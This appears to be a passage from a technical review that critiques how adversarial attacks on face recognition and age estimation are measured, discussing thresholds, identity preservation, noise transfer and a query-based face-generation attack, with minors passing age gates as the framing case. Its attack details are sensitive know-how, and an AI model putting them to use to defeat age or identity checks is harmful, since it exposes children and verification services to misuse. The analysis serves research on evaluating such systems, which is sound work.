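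Even a stated FMR can be wrong. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen methods for making photos unrecognisable and found that ten used the same four thresholds, one per recognition model, which supposedly gave an FMR of 1%. The earliest use they could date was in 2021, and none of the papers using the thresholds explains where they came from. The thresholds do give an FMR of about 1% on aligned face crops, but many of these studies use whole images resized to fit the network, and on those the thresholds wrongly match 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person pairs. A threshold that is too low understates the success of dodging attacks and overstates that of impersonation attacks. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds, two published impersonation results fell by more than half.

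Two papers score the same method on the same dataset at the same nominal false match rate (FMR) thresholds, but their results differ by up to 23.7 points on one model. A nominal FMR is evidently not enough to make results comparable. A study has to measure the FMR with the same cropping and resizing that it uses for the attack.

A change in similarity is also hard to interpret without a threshold. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested an adversarial patch, a small printed-style pattern placed on the face. The patch raised the average similarity to the target from 66% to 77% on a ResNet-50 model and from 18% to 48% on FaceNet. Although similarity rose far more on FaceNet, the ASR there was 27%, half the 54% on ResNet-50. Presumably the ResNet-50 scores needed a smaller increase to count as a match, since even randomly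 chosen faces averaged 68% similarity on that model, compared with 20% on FaceNet.

### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

Researchers can look for the smallest perturbation budget ε at which the attack succeeds on each pair, instead of fixing ε and counting successes. Yang and colleagues did this by binary search and reported the median over all pairs, which is also the budget at which the ASR reaches 50%.

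The smallest perturbation found depends on the attack, so it is only an upper limit on the smallest that could work. For dodging on ArcFace, the median was 1.97 brightness levels out of 255 with the single-step FGSM and 1.53 with BIM, an iterative method much like PGD. The result also depends on the match threshold. On 14 of Yang and colleagues' 15 models, the white-box BIM attack needed a smaller budget for impersonation than for dodging, although they describe impersonation as generally harder. The lenient thresholds probably contributed, and stricter ones might reverse the order.

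### Unstable estimates near the gate

A high flip rate can come from an alteration that doesn't make anyone look older. Suppose it changes each age estimate by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of three years. A child first estimated at 17 then has a 37% chance of reaching 18, one estimated at 15 has a 16% chance, and one estimated at 12 has a 2% chance. If the test set contains many faces near 18, the flip rate will be substantial.

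Selection makes this worse because flip rate and ACR are computed only on people whose first estimate was below the gate, and some of them were included only because that estimate happened to be low. A second, equally noisy estimate will tend to be higher, an effect called regression to the mean.

Shen and colleagues' makeup results fit this pattern at least in part. Makeup had an average ACR of 37% across eight models but shifted age estimates by only 0.05 years on average. Simulated wrinkles raised estimates by an average of 1.5 years but had a lower ACR, 27%. On the five specialised models, makeup flipped 158 of 405 "minor" predictions to "adult" even though it lowered the average estimate by 0.3 years.

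Shen and colleagues conclude that makeup selectively pushes faces near the age gate across it, because 74% of the estimates moved by no more than three years, while 11% rose by an average of 5.9 years from an average starting estimate of 15.9. But if the overall average barely moved, other estimates must have fallen enough to offset those rises. Regression to the mean would also produce upward jumps from low starting estimates.

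A control condition could separate the two explanations. The image editor that added the makeup regenerates the photo, and its output differs each time it runs the same instruction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this variation. The experimenters could have the editor process the same photos with an instruction to change nothing, then resize and score the copies in the same way. If the copies had an ACR of 30%, makeup would account for only about 7 of the 37 points, whereas if they had an ACR of 2%, makeup would probably account for nearly all of them.

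Sarridis and colleagues drew makeup on face images with a fixed routine, so the editing adds no randomness. A model might still react to any mark on a face, so a suitable control would be a mark of similar size and contrast that is unrelated to age.

Counting reverse flips is an easier check because it needs no new images. If an alteration only reshuffled the estimates, about as many minors should move from refused to admitted as from admitted to refused. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if each changed decision were equally likely to go either way. For 18 flips against 6 in the invented test, that probability is about 2%. For 18 against 15 it would be about 73%, although the flip rate would still be 40%.

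The same problem can arise in recognition. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), which used radio interference to disturb the images, counts an attack on a person as successful if that person's false non-match rate rises at all, so a chance increase would count. The study also reports false non-match rates with and without interference at false match rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. These are more informative because they show the size of the change.

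### A fair test of both kinds of model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. The paper is about attempts to make generative AI systems break their rules, but it illustrates the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing an age estimator attacked at 4/255 with a recognition model attacked at 8/255 would be the same mistake. So would giving one attacker five tries and the other only one, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

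A fair comparison would test both models on the same minors, each with a known age and at least two photos, so the recognition model has a separate one on file. The attacker would have the same access to each model and use the same algorithm, number of steps and perturbation budget. The budget should apply to the original photo, before each model crops it. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed how much cropping can matter. When they put finished images from one attack through realistic alignment and cropping, instead of resizing the whole photo, the dodging rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3%.

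Zhang and Sun's test suite makes conditions equal in another way, by running every recognition system on one fixed set of perturbed faces. It scores each type and size of perturbation separately, which matters because one system was among the most robust to pose changes but among the least robust to adversarial glasses. Its scores correlate with those of fresh PGD attacks at 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the perturbation. In a comparison with age estimators, a fixed set would suit appearance changes but not optimised noise, because images optimised against a recognition model would test only whether the attack transfers to the age estimator. For optimised noise, the same attack procedure should be run separately on each model.

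Thresholds are harder to match because no cosine-similarity threshold is equivalent to an age gate of 18. Experimenters could choose thresholds that give equal error rates before the attack, such as 5% of minors admitted and 5% of genuine pairs refused. But a gate that admits only 5% of minors might have to be set well above 18, so they should also report results at thresholds that services use. In both cases, they should state the error rates before the attack and count successes only among faces that the model got right before the attack. If the software finds no face in an altered photo, the attack on the age gate fails because nobody gets in. Parlayıcı and colleagues count the same outcome as successful dodging, which makes sense for someone hiding from a search but not for someone trying to log in.

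Attack success rates should be compared at more than one perturbation budget (ε). In Parlayıcı and colleagues' black-box dodging tests, success rose from 3.2% at 8/255 to 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. Any two models with curves like this would look safe at the lowest budget and vulnerable at the highest. Switching to realistic cropping lowered success by 2.7, 22.2 and 5.2 percentage points at these three budgets, although its effect on the similarity score hardly varied. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in similarity. That works for comparing recognition models, but an age attack and a recognition attack can be compared only by ε. The clearest comparison would plot success against ε for each attack and give the median smallest successful ε.

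The test also needs random noise of the same size as a control. FGSM changes every pixel value so that all the changes move the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. If the model is roughly linear and the gradients for all n pixel values are equally large, random noise typically moves the score √n times less than the attack, or about 443 times less for a 256 × 256 colour crop. If the attack raises an age estimate by 7.8 years, the noise would then typically move it by about a week. If random noise flips the result for many faces, the estimates are unstable, and the experimenters should report how far the attack's flip rate exceeds the noise's.

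Each rate needs a confidence interval. For 18 flips out of 45, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 55%, and for DEX's 34 out of 41 Shen and colleagues give 69% to 92%. When both attacks use the same people, experimenters can also count the faces on which only the age attack worked and the faces on which only the recognition attack worked, then apply McNemar's test to the two counts. If each person has several photos, the intervals should come from resampling people rather than photos, because attacks on photos of the same face tend to succeed or fail together.

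## How is identity preservation measured?

When a service checks age and identity on the same selfie, a 15-year-old who alters the image to raise his estimated age may pass the age check, but he will still fail the identity check if the image no longer matches his photo on file.

Identity preservation is the degree to which an altered image still matches the same person, but researchers use the phrase for three different findings. A recognition model may still match the altered face to the person, people may still recognise the person, or the image may look much like the original. An automated identity check depends only on the model's match. Human recognition matters if staff review the photo.

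### Match, recognition and resemblance

Software decides whether two faces match as it does in face verification, by checking the similarity of their embeddings against a threshold. To measure human recognition, researchers would have to show people pairs of photos, including unaltered pairs as a baseline, and ask whether both photos show the same person. Few do this. Resemblance is much easier to measure because software can compare the altered image directly with the original.

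The commonest measure of pixel distance is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change in a pixel value, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Moving every value by 2 levels out of 255 gives 42.1 dB, and moving every value by 8 gives 30.1 dB. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the two images' activations inside a neural network. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) lists the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) among the usual quality measures. FID compares a whole set of altered images with a whole set of originals. A low FID means that the altered faces look plausible, but it isn't evidence that each one resembles the person in the original image.

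Some studies measure visible change and identity separately. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to measure the visible change to a protected photo, and an identity score to check whether a face-swapping program's output still resembles the source person.

An image can look unchanged and still fail to match. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, changes of about 2 brightness levels made ArcFace miss half of the same-person matches, though an image altered that little has a PSNR of at least 42 dB. Drawing a moustache that changes 1% of the pixel values by 100 levels gives a lower PSNR, 28 dB, but the person's friends would still recognize him, and a recognition model might too.

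Face recognition models can also match faces that look like different people to human viewers. In *SIDeR*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) generate faces meant to hide a person's identity from human viewers while still letting machines verify it. Across four recognition models and two datasets, an average of 97.4% of the final images matched. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports over 93% success against Amazon's face comparison service with faces that look different from the target.

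Bao and colleagues include human judgement in their definition of a good result, but the metrics they list (match rates, FID, PSNR and SSIM) don't use human raters. They also report a PSNR of 42.6 dB on one dataset. This figure compares the generated face before and after the method hides extra data in it, so it doesn't measure how closely the face resembles its owner.

### Writing the match into the attack

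Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, put identity preservation into the attack's own objective. Their aim was privacy: a driving-licence photo, for example, should serve for identity matching but not for profiling its owner. For an original image I and an altered image T, they minimise

f(T) + ‖I − T‖² + D(Id_I, Id_T)

The term f(T) changes the attribute. It is the highest class probability minus the probability of the wanted class, so it reaches zero when the wanted class has the highest probability. The middle term, the squared image distance, keeps the picture looking the same, and D, the distance between the two embeddings, keeps the match. The loss needs separate terms for these distances because, as noted above, resemblance and matching are different things.

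The same method would suit an age gate if f(T) were the number of years by which the estimate falls below the threshold. But Chhabra and colleagues' identity experiment changed gender, not age, so it is only indirect evidence about age attacks.

On MUCT, a set of webcam portraits, the classifier correctly identified gender in 3,367 of 3,706 photos before the attack and in none afterwards. A separate test on celebrity photos, which did not use the identity term, altered gender, smiling and attractiveness together. The share of smiling faces that the classifier labelled as smiling fell from 64.6% to 0.02%. These were white-box attacks, optimised against the same classifier that then scored them.

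The paper used the OpenFace recognition model in the loss and tested on both OpenFace and VGGFace, which was held out. The identification test compared MUCT photos, before and after alteration, with a gallery holding one photo of each person. The verification test used 6,000 pairs from the LFWcrop dataset, with one photo in each pair altered. The paper presents the results as curves without stating rates, and describes "low variation" in identification and "minimal effect" on verification for the two models. Those phrases don't show how many genuine users would have failed a check at a given false match rate (FMR).

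The gallery test is also fairly easy to pass. A person stays at the top of the ranking as long as nobody else in the gallery scores higher, even if their similarity score has dropped well below a verification threshold, and MUCT has only 276 people. VGGFace was also not a fully independent matcher, because the gender classifier under attack was itself a fine-tuned VGGFace. Attacking such a closely related model may have made the test harder to pass, but the result doesn't show how an unrelated matcher would respond.

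### From gender to age

Hiding an attribute while keeping the match is an older idea than this loss. Othman and Ross proposed it in 2014 and blended each face with one of the opposite gender. In *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017), Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues trained a network that alters any photo in a single pass, without a new optimisation for each image. Its training loss also had three terms, for realism, gender and matching, and used feedback from a gender classifier and a face matcher.

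They used commercial software for the evaluation instead of those two helper models, because results on the helper models would have been biased. The table gives the gender classifier's error rate and the true match rate (the share of same-person pairs accepted) at a false match rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Gender errors before | Gender errors after | True matches before | True matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
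| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 99.88% | 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 90.29% | 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 94.97% | 90.81% |

Mirjalili and colleagues conclude that the alteration does not substantially affect matching, but it did increase the share of same-person pairs that were refused. That share rose from 0.12% to 1.56% on MUCT, a thirteenfold increase, and from about one in ten to one in six on LFW. Part of the reason is that the matching term acted only on a version of each photo whose gender was meant to stay the same. Those versions kept a true match rate of 90.02% on LFW.

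*Gender Privacy* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2018) followed with an ensemble of such networks, which produces several versions of each photo in the hope that at least one will mislead a gender classifier that the designers have never seen.

*PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) added age to the altered attributes. It can change gender, race and age separately or together. When it aimed for "old", a commercial age estimator's mean absolute error reached about 15 years on four datasets and 20 on a fifth, compared with about 5 years when it left age alone. The paper measured identity preservation with three face matchers not used in training, and their performance curves were close to those for the original photos. Removing the face-matching term from the training loss made the faces look more realistic but severely reduced matching performance, so a realistic face does not guarantee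 that identity is preserved.

PrivacyNet falls short of testing an age gate. Its youngest training group included everyone up to age 30, so 15-year-olds and 25-year-olds were grouped together. It reports age results as mean absolute errors rather than counts of people who cross a threshold. For two of the datasets, those errors include the estimator's ordinary error because the estimates were compared with true age. PrivacyNet leaves the effect on human viewers for later work.

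Among more recent papers, *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) and *TEMPER* (2026) protect the stored embedding rather than the photo, so they would make no difference to an age estimator that sees the selfie. *FAIC-Attack* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an identity constraint to an attack on age estimates, and *Invisible Face Rethinking Facial Attribute Privacy in Social Media Photo Sharing* uses adversarial perturbations to protect attributes that include age.

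Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, edit age visibly instead. They convert a photo into 512 numbers that an image generator can turn back into a face, shift those numbers in a direction associated with age, and generate the edited face. They then measure how far the apparent age can shift while 75% of the faces still match. With the recognition model EdgeFace-S, children's faces could range in estimated age from 2 to 30. A child estimated at 30 would pass any adult age gate, so this result is the most direct sign that a face can change greatly in apparent age and still match.

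### How a match rate can flatter

Identity preservation usually scores highest on a matcher that was used in the loss, because the edit was optimised against that model. Luevano and colleagues criticise earlier work on face ageing for relying on one recognition model, and their own results support this criticism. The range of ages that kept 75% of matches was narrower on IResNet50 than on EdgeFace-S, so an attacker who tuned an edit to EdgeFace-S could fail on IResNet50.

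Measured identity preservation also depends on the reference photo. Luevano and colleagues compared each edited face with the original of the same photo, whereas a service would compare it with a different photo on file. Suppose an edit turns a selfie's embedding by 40 degrees, so that its similarity to the original selfie is 0.77, and the original's similarity to the photo on file is 0.60. If the two displacements are perpendicular, the edited selfie's similarity to the photo on file is 0.77 × 0.60, or about 0.46. At a threshold of 0.5, the edited selfie would match the original but not the photo on file.

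A lenient threshold hides damage to identity, since two images can become much less similar and still count as a match. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) tests the same attacks on ArcFace at three thresholds. For the Frank-Wolfe attack, the score (apparently the share of images that count as a match) was 0.556 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.413 at 1 in 10,000 and 0.145 at 1 in 100,000.

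The 97.4% match rate in *SIDeR* was measured at much looser thresholds, with a nominal FMR of 1%, and the true FMR seems to have been several times that. In the same comparison, unaltered photos "succeeded" 5.4% of the time on average, and 13.3% on one model and dataset. A photo always matches itself, so these were presumably comparisons between different people. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same kind of fault in other studies.

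Average scores can hide failures, which the share of images scoring above a stated threshold would show. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports average confidence scores of about 77.5 and 63.0 out of 100 from two commercial face-matching services, and *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports averages from the same two services. An average of 77.5 could mean that all 100 images scored 77.5, or that 75 scored 100 and 25 scored 10. With a match threshold of 70, every image passes in the first case, but a quarter fail in the second. With a threshold of 80, no images pass in the first case, but three-quarters still pass in the second.

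These cautions apply in reverse to dodging, where the attacker wants the match to fail. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes a dodging loss that combines an identity term with a limit on the perturbation, much as Chhabra and colleagues did to preserve the match. Over the same pairs and at the same threshold, the match rate and the dodging rate add up to 100%. The 83.45% match rate on LFW is therefore equivalent to a dodging rate of 16.55%, of which 9.71 points were present before any photo was altered.

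Dodging results do not directly measure how much an age attack affects identity matching. A dodging perturbation moves the embedding in the most damaging direction available, while an age perturbation moves it only as a side effect, which an attacker can reduce further by including a matching term.

### Both conditions on the same image

Even honest figures for age and identity can mislead when they stand apart. Suppose an attacker alters 100 selfies, of which 80 cross the age threshold and 90 still match. If the ten that lost their match are all among the 20 that failed the age gate anyway, 80 selfies pass both checks. If those ten are all among the 80 that crossed the threshold, only 70 do. In general, for an age success rate a and a match rate m on the same images,

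max(0, a + m − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(a, m)

If the two outcomes were independent, the joint rate here would be 72%, but there is reason to doubt that they are. *From Cradle to Cane* (2025), which describes a method for ageing faces with an image generator, starts from the observation that identity is preserved better in small age changes than in large ones. The images whose age changed enough to pass the gate may therefore be the ones that stopped matching, which would put the joint rate near the bottom of its range.

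When one of the rates is low, the upper limit on the share of images that succeed on both measures can be many times the lower limit. On LFW, 18.8% of the photos altered by the semi-adversarial network misled the commercial gender classifier, and 83.45% of same-person pairs matched. If both rates described the same set of images, between 2.3% and 18.8% of them would have both misled the classifier and matched.

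PrivacyNet likewise reports its age and matching results separately. Luevano and colleagues come closest to a joint measure by plotting the gain in apparent age against the share of faces that still match. The plot shows how matching declines as apparent age rises, but it gives an average gain at each match rate, not the number of children who pass both checks. They also found that redrawing a face without ageing it lowered the age estimator's result, so part of any edit only offsets that drop.

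A usable joint rate would be the share of minors whose altered selfies pass both the age check and the face match. It would include only minors whose unaltered selfies fail the age check and match a separate photo on file. A study would need to state the thresholds for both checks and use a face matcher that was not used to create the alterations.

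## How easily does optimised noise defeat face recognition?

An attacker who can compute an undefended recognition model's gradients can defeat it with very little noise. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, changes of less than two brightness levels out of 255 flipped half of the decisions on each of 15 models. Outsiders rarely have such access, so they usually have to optimise the noise on another model and transfer it to the target. How well this works depends heavily on both models.

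### The 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested this kind of transfer. The organisers built all the optimised noise on one ArcFace model and tried it on the entrants' recognition models. To help entrants prepare, they supplied photos from two public collections and copies altered by ten attack methods. The final test used 11,000 pairs of photos showing the same person and 100,000 pairs showing different people. These were good-quality portraits, similar to visa photos, that the entrants never saw.

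The organisers used four dodging methods, two of which add optimised noise. SI-FGSM computes gradients over several scaled copies of the image, which helps the noise transfer to other models, and PI-FGSM concentrates the noise in small patches. The organisers also used these two methods for impersonation. Of the other two dodging methods, one corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values and the other draws a grid of black lines over the face. Entrants could train on PI-FGSM examples, but the other three methods were new to them.

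The score for each entry was

robustness = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

where EER is the equal error rate under attack and ASR the attack success rate. A model that makes many mistakes on clean photos scores badly even if the attack adds few more. The table therefore gives the clean error rate next to the success rates for optimised noise.

| Entry | EER on clean photos | PI-FGSM dodging | PI-FGSM impersonation | SI-FGSM dodging | SI-FGSM impersonation |
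|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 0 | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent, entry 1 | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

On the first three entries, dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is generally easier and say that all teams' results agree, but impersonation succeeded more often against SaeidUCC's model when both goals used the same noise. Even without an attack, that model wrongly matches about 39% of different-person pairs at the threshold where its two error rates are equal, so most of its 47% impersonation rate may be ordinary error. The paper doesn't give the threshold behind the success rates, so the exact share is unknown.

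The impersonation noise may also have had almost no effect on Gradient Ascent. Under SI-FGSM impersonation, the equal error rate of Gradient Ascent's entry 0 was 12.5%, slightly lower than on clean photos. Team-Roma's rose from 4.1% to 4.5%. The dodging version of the same noise had a modest effect, raising those rates to 15.0% and 6.5%.

These results come from defended models. Team-Roma blurred each image before recognition, Gradient Ascent ran a denoising network, and SaeidUCC trained on perturbed images. The paper gives no perturbation budget, so the rates can't be compared with results at 8/255. Cruder alterations worked far more often. Corrupted bits let 82% to nearly 100% of dodging attempts through, and grid lines let through 54% to 73%, but anyone looking at the photo would notice both alterations.

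In a separate track, entrants tried to tell altered images from clean ones. The winning detector missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Most detectors were almost perfect on the noise but worse on the grid lines.

### Which models share a weakness

*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* shows more clearly which models noise transfers between. De-identification software uses a recognition model to read the identity in a photo, then draws a new face with a different identity. If noise makes the model misread the photo, the new face may still match the real person. The paper tests attacks on software that uses ArcFace, varying the model on which the attacker computes gradients. The table shows how many of the redrawn faces still matched the real person, averaged over six recognition models at a false match rate (FMR) of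 1 in 1,000.

| Model used to build the attack | Faces that still matched |
|---|---|
| ArcFace itself (white-box) | 20.1% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% |
| CosFace | 8.5% |
| AdaFace | 7.4% |
| MagFace | 4.3% |
| A ResNet-50 trained on general images | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% |
| No attack | 0.2% |

ElasticFace, CosFace, AdaFace and MagFace all learn to separate faces by angle, as ArcFace does. FaceNet learns from straight-line distances, and attacks built on it worked no better than attacks built on a network that had never trained on face recognition. Switching the attacker's objective from cosine to straight-line distance made almost no difference with any of these models, so the low transfer from FaceNet probably comes from the model itself.

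The percentages are averages over both optimised noise and distortions such as fog and snow. An attack also counts only if the fully redrawn face matches, which is much harder than making one model miss a match. The ranking of the source models is therefore more informative than the rates.

The ranking agrees with a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that noise built on FaceNet transferred worst to other models, while noise transferred well between models from the same architecture family. But FaceNet differs from the ArcFace group in both architecture and training, and neither study separates the effects of the two.

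In *FaceSec* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of knowing a model's architecture from the effect of knowing its training data. They attacked five models that identified faces from a set of 100 known people, using one test photo per person and noise of up to 8/255. An attacker who didn't know the architecture built the noise on a combination of the other four, and one who didn't have the training photos used a substitute set. The table gives the dodging success rate for each level of knowledge.

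| Target | Neither | Training data only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture matters significantly more than knowing the training data. For noise, this is clear only on VGGFace and FaceNet. On the three ArcFace models, the difference is between 5 and 9 percentage points and changes direction once. With 100 photos, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Much of the evidence for their conclusion comes from attacks with printed glasses, stickers and masks, where the gaps are far larger.

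The design may also make access to the training data look less important than it is. The substitute set contained other photos of the same 100 people, so an attacker without the training data still knew everyone the model could identify, unlike a real outsider.

The same table gives the fairest measure of how much white-box access helps an attacker, because the budget and the photos stay fixed. Full knowledge raised the success rate by 54 points on VGGFace and by 12 to 17 points on the other four models. On those four, even the attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data succeeded at least 80% of the time.

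Those rates come from models that choose among known people. For face verification, Tong and colleagues tested two models in the zero-knowledge setting, with the threshold set at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Noise succeeded in 26% of attempts on VGGFace and 55% on FaceNet, compared with 40% and 83% in the naming task. They describe verification systems as more vulnerable overall, which is true of the glasses, stickers and masks on these two models but not of the noise.

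They also looked for one noise pattern that would work on a whole batch of photos. A pattern shared among five photos succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, but one shared among twenty succeeded only 3% to 21% of the time. This fits the geometry of dodging described earlier.

The test suite by Zhang and Sun measures robustness fairly well with a fixed collection of altered faces, which would be unlikely if noise transferred between models only by luck. They altered 6,000 face pairs against a single ArcFace-trained model and kept up to about 100 versions of each pair. A search algorithm then picked roughly 1.6% of the versions so that five recognition models' scores on them corresponded to the same models' results under PGD attacks.

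The correlation with PGD results still averaged 0.95 on models outside that group, but there were at most four of them, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match. Under changed lighting, the suite ranked the models correctly but gave visibly different scores from PGD. Such a suite can suggest which of two models is weaker, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

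### How little noise is enough

White-box attacks show how sensitive a model is without relying on transfer from another model. Yang and colleagues tested 15 undefended models with the BIM attack and measured the smallest perturbation that succeeded. Each model's median ranged from 1.06 brightness levels (SphereFace) to 1.78 (one version of CosFace) for dodging, and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation.

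For the black-box tests, they allowed 8 levels and 100 steps instead of 20. They built noise on four public models and sent the images to commercial face-matching services from Microsoft and Tencent. Against Microsoft's service, dodging succeeded in 76.7% of attempts and impersonation in 65.0%. The attacks succeeded less often against Tencent's. The noise limit was more than four times what was typically enough in the white-box tests, yet the transferred noise still failed in about a quarter to a third of attempts on Microsoft's service. Both services have probably changed since 2020, so these rates are only of historical interest.

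Yao, Jain and Liu (2024), in *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition*, found similar sensitivity in a newer model, AdaFace, with an unusual attack. Their noise does no harm until someone adds a watermark, a hidden 48-bit label that marks who owns the image. With full access to the model, they searched for noise and a watermark message that together minimise

s(watermarked photo, reference) − s(unwatermarked photo, reference)

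The first term breaks the match once the watermark is added, and the second preserves the match until then. The test used two photos each of 1,000 people and a cosine threshold of 0.3.

| Noise budget | Pairs matched without watermark | Pairs matched with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| 4/255 | 98.3% | 2.4% |

Yao and colleagues report that the match rate was 67.2 percentage points lower at 2/255, and 95.9 points lower at 4/255, for noisy photos with the watermark than for the same noisy photos without it. The noise had raised the match rate without the watermark, because half of the objective rewards a better match. Measured from the 81.8% of clean pairs that matched, the falls are 56.8 and 79.4 points.

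The budget doesn't include the watermark's own changes, and the attacker chose the watermark's message, which caused a loss of 7.9 points even without noise. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of 2/255 noise, but it does show that a white-box attacker can control the similarity score precisely, since one pattern of at most 4 levels can lift nearly all genuine pairs above the threshold in one condition and push nearly all of them below it in another.

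### A new face instead of noise

The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* is different because it generates a face from scratch. The generated face is meant to match a chosen person while looking like someone else, for example someone of another gender. The attack has no original photo to stay close to, and therefore no ε.

The attacker compares the target's photo with 100 fixed probe faces and uses the similarity scores roughly as coordinates. Software on the attacker's own computer then turns those coordinates into a face with the desired trait. If an embedding has d numbers and the probe faces span k independent directions, the best approximation within that span has an average cosine similarity to the target of about

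√(k / d)

For k = 100 and d = 512, this is 0.44. The paper gives typical match thresholds of 0.34 or below, so 100 comparisons leave some margin. About 60 would be enough on average if everything else worked perfectly.

In tests on Amazon's face comparison service, between 67% and 94% of the generated faces matched at the default threshold of 0.8, depending on the photos, the chosen gender and the face generator. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, between 0% and 13.7% matched. On a set of celebrity portraits, 92% to 99% matched at 0.8 and 9% to 41% matched at 0.99.

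The attack takes 100 queries per target. The attacker also has to compare all 4,950 distinct pairs of probe faces once in advance. In the best-performing test, leaving out the correction based on those comparisons lowered success from 94% to 69% at the default threshold and from 13.7% to 0.4% at the strict one.

None of the 100 queries depends on the answer to another, so the attacker can send them as one batch. That makes the attack harder to spot than one that adjusts an image thousands of times in response to the scores. The attack only works if the service returns a score, because "match" or "no match" alone would not give the attacker any coordinates.

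### What makes a match hard to break

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, impersonation usually needed less noise than dodging, but it succeeded less often when the noise had to transfer from another model, both to Microsoft's service and to three of the four IJCB entries. This is probably because noise built on another model moves the target model's embedding partly in an unintended direction. For example, if a transferred perturbation turns an embedding by 60 degrees in a random direction, a genuine similarity of 0.60 falls to about 0.30, which breaks the match at a threshold of 0.4. The similarity to a stranger's photo hardly changes, because a random direction in 512 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one the impersonator needs. Access to the target model therefore matters more for impersonation than for dodging.

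The results on Amazon's service show how much a strict threshold can hinder impersonation, but a strict threshold also makes dodging easier. In the de-identification study, tightening the threshold from a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduced the white-box match rate from 20.1% to 7.3%.

The role of architecture is less certain. Yang and colleagues call it more critical than the training loss, but their figures support this only for dodging. In dodging attacks, the median budget varied by a factor of 1.52 across eight models with the same loss but different backbones (core networks), and by 1.26 across five models with the same backbone but different losses. For impersonation, the factors were 1.42 and 1.53 respectively.

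AM-IR and CosFace-IR, two of the five models with the same backbone, were also trained with the same loss formula under different names. Their median dodging budgets were 1.41 and 1.78 levels, and no two of the five differed by more. Training settings and match thresholds can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

All these differences are small in absolute terms. No architecture or ordinary loss in the benchmark raised the median BIM budget to even two levels. Training on perturbed images raised it to about ten, but considerably reduced accuracy on clean photos.

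## How easily does optimised noise defeat age estimation?

An attacker with full access to an age estimator can ruin its estimates with faint noise. Researchers know much less about how such noise works on a model the attacker can't inspect, because far less has been published on attacking age estimators than on attacking face recognition. Shen and colleagues write that earlier attacks on face software targeted recognition, not age estimation. Most of the physical attacks that Sarridis and colleagues review also targeted recognition.

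The few exceptions include tests of noise on age classifiers, a privacy tool that hides age along with other traits, an optimised watermark and a comparison of demographic groups. None appears to report how many minors get past an age gate with an optimised attack.

### With full access to the model

Liao (2018), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, attacked two networks that sort faces into eight age groups. Both began as face recognition networks and were then trained on Adience, a set of 26,580 everyday photos. The attack takes a small random step and then a single gradient step. The table shows the share of photos each network put in the right age group.

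| Largest change per pixel value | VGG16-Face | ResNet50-Face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| 4/256 | 12.1% | 21.8% |
| 8/256 | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 16/256 | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| 32/256 | 4.0% | 4.3% |

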